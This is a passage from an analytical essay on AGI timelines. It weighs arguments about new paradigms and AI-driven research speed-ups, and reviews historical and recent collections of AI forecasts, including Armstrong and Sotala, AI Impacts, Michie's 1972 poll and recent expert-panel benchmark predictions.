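|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| 20 | 37 years | 28 years | 6 years |

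Whether 5 ideas are missing or 20 matters a great deal if the speed-up is weak but hardly at all if it is strong, so with a strong speed-up Benson-Tilsen could be right about the number and still wrong about the date. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky similarly identified the key question as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement comes from using a better mind to build the next one.

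### Machines that search for better designs

Computers have already found some improvements to AI methods. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary program to modify a transformer. Two small changes gave most of the benefit, and with the new design a model with 500 million parameters needed about a quarter of the training compute of a standard one. In 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores them. It made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%.

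Both searches had a starting program and a number to improve. A search for a new kind of learning algorithm may have neither, since the first version might do worse than a mature language model on every existing test. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses Maxwell's equations as a comparison. An AI trained on nineteenth-century measurements might have predicted electrical effects perfectly without ever suggesting radio waves, because its predictions didn't require a simpler theory. The essay argues that present systems predict well within an existing framework but are not set up to replace it. The two rejected results in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fit this account.

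Altman is more hopeful. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him in early 2026 as betting that a new architecture can be found that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus interprets this as a retreat from Altman's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. It is a retreat only if Altman thinks the new architecture is necessary for AGI, rather than just much better than the present one.

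Byrnes expects language models to help with the search as programming tools and online paper archives do. He says he might not care if they found the new method by themselves, because his concern is what happens afterwards. But that would affect his estimate of the research needed. If thousands of agents can each do a useful day's work, they could do 30 person-years of research in days or weeks, and even the thousands of person-years his critics might expect could be done quickly. Experiments on large clusters would then probably limit the pace more than the supply of researchers would.

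### Nine years since the transformer

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how much time that buys. He uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the latest breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years for the next is

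$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

Alexander dates transformers to 2017, nine years before his essay. The chance of another breakthrough of that size is 50% within nine more years (1 − 9/18) and 25% within three (1 − 9/12). For a breakthrough as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. Needing a new paradigm is therefore a poor reason to assume that AGI is decades away.

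The calculation is useful against complacency, but its results depend on which breakthroughs Alexander lists. If the reasoning models of 2024 count, the last breakthrough was two years ago, and the rule gives a 25% chance of another within eight months. The list also has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning, partly because it omits the spread of backpropagation in 1986. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected to wait nine more years, and would have given a 21% chance to a wait of at least the 34 years that the list implies. More importantly, the rule estimates when a new paradigm will arrive, and that paradigm might not be enough for AGI either. If only half of such breakthroughs would be enough, the 25% chance falls to about 12%.

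Alexander expects little delay after the discovery. He writes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were taken up by scaling, and that the data centres now exist. He is probably right for a method that runs well on present chips, which do large, regular matrix calculations very quickly. A method in which only a few scattered cells are active at any time, as in Numenta's work, could waste much of the chips' capacity.

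He also argues that companies have no reason to switch while language models still improve with more compute. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then progress at the old rate. He therefore expects much smoother progress than Byrnes, who expects the new method to start far behind and then overtake everything. The confusion could last longer, since neural networks existed for decades before researchers had the data and hardware to make them work. But the search for alternatives has already begun. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes researchers who have left the leading AI companies to build them, though it offers little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

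### Observations that would separate the views

| Observation | Whom it would support |
|---|---|
| A system built on a language model founds and runs a large company without human help | Demski, against Byrnes |
| A system trained on about ten chips, without imitating human text, does valuable work that language models can't | Byrnes |
| That system then needs thousands of person-years to become superhuman | Byrnes's critics, and to some extent Hanson |
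| AI agents discover a change as large as the transformer, and it works at full scale | Demski |
| Every improvement exposes another basic weakness, and the intervals don't get shorter | Benson-Tilsen |
| One company's lead over the others keeps growing | Yudkowsky, against Hanson |
| Language models stall, and another method resumes progress within months at the same rate | Alexander |

Several of these signs would come too late to be much use as a warning. Byrnes expects his new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, and he puts it 5 to 25 years away. If he is right, the chance that it arrives in any one of those years is roughly 5%, so a year with no sign of it is nearly as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. A reader who gives his theory a 50% chance should lower that only to about 49% after such a year.

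His claim that language models will never reach AGI is easier to test, and companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars to test it. A cheaper test would be to repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models, using many more unpublished research questions and judges who don't know which papers came from a machine. If the judges accepted a steadily rising share of the results, that would favour Demski. If the agents kept improving at engineering but their research ideas stayed as weak as before, Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes would have a better case that something important is missing.

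## What collections of past forecasts show

People remember Simon's and Goertzel's forecasts partly because they failed. Few people today would quote a researcher who had said in 1957, more cautiously, that general AI would take a century. Famous failures therefore can't show how often forecasters are wrong, or whether they usually expect AI too early. Since 2012 several groups have collected forecasts more systematically, and others have asked large panels to forecast events that have since happened.

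### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave one with a 50% chance. Some statements were harder to convert. "Within thirty years" may mean a range with its midpoint fifteen years away, or a date thirty years away, so he judged from the context.

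The forecast dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which appeared in 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Such a date is close enough to make the work seem important, but too far off for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala call this clustering weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

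The experts' forecasts were spread over the years ahead almost exactly like non-experts' forecasts, and much like the 15 forecasts that had already failed. This suggests that the experts arrived at their dates by similar means, though it doesn't prove that they were no more accurate, since most of the dates still lay in the future. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who forecast AGI get almost no feedback of this kind.

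### Plans, grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions about AI into four types: dates, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field. A *plan* is a claim that carrying out certain steps will achieve a certain goal. Most recipes for AGI are plans, and Goertzel's was a plan with a date. Armstrong and Sotala left plans for later papers, so their 95 predicted dates don't give a success rate for recipes.

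Armstrong and Sotala usefully distinguish forecasts that assume only "grind" remains, meaning hard work and money, from those that depend on a new insight. People estimate grind fairly well. Video games take a lot of creative work, for example, and often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Insight is much harder to schedule, and mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. An estimate based on grind is therefore worth believing only if the forecaster has shown that no insight is missing. Armstrong and Sotala thought few forecasts passed this test. Their best example of one that did came from the proposal to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

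Someone who announces a recipe for general AI is claiming that only routine work remains. Turing made this claim when he called the remaining problem mainly one of programming, and Voss makes it when he asks for fifty more people. But Rosenblatt's perceptron still needed a method for training the middle layers, which required a new insight that no budget for building perceptrons would have included.

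### People who build AGI expect it sooner

The research group AI Impacts later cleaned up the data, as described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not about general AI. It also added a few forecasts, for a total of 65. For each one, it recorded the earliest year by which the forecast implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The median of these years was 2037.

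People who made forecasts before 2000 expected AI in about as many years as people who made them later. The six earliest forecasts, all from before 1980, were more optimistic. Each was shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance one time in 64.

The clearest difference in forecasts was between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 others. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. She considers three explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. They may know more because they are closer to the work. Or optimists may be more likely to join the field.

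The third explanation could produce a large gap even if neither group is better informed. Suppose 100 equally knowledgeable researchers guess when AGI will arrive, and their guesses are spread evenly over the next 100 years. Half of those who expect AGI within 40 years choose to work on it, but only a tenth of the rest do. The median guess is then about 26 years among the AGI researchers and 59 among the others.

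Grace found that all three explanations would produce roughly the pattern in the data, so the data can't show which is right. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of about two decades as a likely upper limit on the bias from optimists joining the field.

Early dates are also more likely to enter such a collection. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original data included his prediction but not his opponent's. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where people predict because they were asked to, and estimates that such effects shift the median by less than a decade.

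Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in the sample came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute had close ties to the futurists, so its searchers may have found the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

### Checking the famous quotations

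Muehlhauser also read the original sources and concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as something that might arrive in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. The collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI by individuals for the years between 1971 and 1992. So AI researchers have not promised AGI within twenty years in every decade, though people often assume they have.

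Some of the best-known quotations are also unreliable. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and, according to a researcher who had helped the reporter, described robot demonstrations the reporter never saw.

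Minsky later said that his view at the time was closer to his colleague John McCarthy's joke that AI would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing this before 1981. But in 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He looks less reckless without the *Life* quotation, but the forecast he did make was still far too early.

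The mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts, which show how one person's dates can move:

| Year | Good's forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that bring an explosion in science by 1978 | 16 |
| 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

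All three fall within the most common range in Armstrong and Sotala's data. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's predicted date moved sixteen years later.

His 1962 forecast also included a rough plan and a cost estimate. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, but he gave no method for doing so. He expected that a machine equivalent to a baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton a little more than that. People would educate the baby Newton and ask it to design a better machine. He put the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

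Some people at the time were less optimistic. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser suspects he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of reading, but more than 40 hours would probably have brought him closer to Pierce and Shannon. He admits it is hard to be sure, because he already knew what had happened since.

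The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll that Donald Michie published in 1973. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The last group was right, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2022.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer in Michie's poll, about fifty years, was longer than in nearly all later surveys, which gave thirty to forty. The poll seems to have offered only a few possible answers, so some people who meant 35 years may have chosen 50. Still, she counts 63 answers in it, while the collection of public forecasts has only 11 others from before 1980. If the two disagree about how optimistic people were at the time, the poll probably deserves more weight. But it came sixteen years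 after the field began, so it can't show what researchers expected in the 1950s.

### Panels that expected too little

By contrast, recent forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). In late 2025 it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented that 33% meant only 5 problems out of 15, so the result is less precise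 than it looks.

The table adds forecasts from other surveys. The third row uses METR's time horizon, but at 80% success instead of 50%.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025 (asked in 2022) | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | It happened in July 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
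| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, a test of computer use, at the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but not always. The olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), and the task-length figures from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which judged most of that year's median forecasts fairly close. The main exception was a hacking benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Open Philanthropy found no overall bias in a tournament on AI progress at Metaculus, a forecasting website.

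Long-range dates have also moved a lot. In October 2023 Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the same question had produced a date of 2060. These dates are 13 years apart, so at least one must be wrong by more than six years.

Sceptics have had to give up some of their evidence too. In early 2025 some cited ARC-AGI-2, where most leading models scored close to zero, as a reason to think AGI was far away. Within a year the best score was about 85%. Sceptics who treated the low scores as important evidence should give some weight to the high ones, though these don't show that AGI is near.

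The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expect AGI much later than most AI companies do. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and named 2050 as the likely year if that happens. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that panel members disagreed widely and that each was very uncertain.

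### Using a base rate

Every forecast of AGI that has come due has failed, so the *base rate* of success, meaning how often similar forecasts have come true, is zero. This doesn't show that the next forecast will almost certainly fail, because no forecast of AGI's arrival can have come true until AGI exists, however good the forecaster is.

Suppose someone had forecast once a decade since 1960 that AGI was twenty years away, and suppose AGI arrives in 2035. By 2026, the five forecasts due in 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 would all have failed. The record would be the same if AGI were never going to arrive. The five failures are also not independent trials, because all the forecasts are about one event.

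How credible a forecast looks also depends on which past forecasts it is compared with. A company that says its language models will lead to AGI within three years resembles the researchers who announced AGI too early, which suggests a later date than the company gives. It also resembles the people who predicted large benchmark gains within a year or two, and who were often right when expert panels were too cautious. That suggests taking the company's near-term claims more seriously. Neither comparison shows how far high benchmark scores are from general intelligence.

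The collections justify distrusting a date that rests only on an expert's feeling, but they don't show how to correct it. For example, an AGI researcher might expect success in 5 years. If such researchers typically predict half the time their projects need, the corrected figure is 10 years. If the whole 18-year gap between their predictions and those of other AI researchers is due to their error, the corrected figure is 23 years. If they expect AGI sooner because they know more, the 5-year estimate might need no correction.

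A base rate also leaves out everything specific to the design. In 1958 it would have been the same for GPS and the perceptron, both new programs with a few small successes and very confident inventors.
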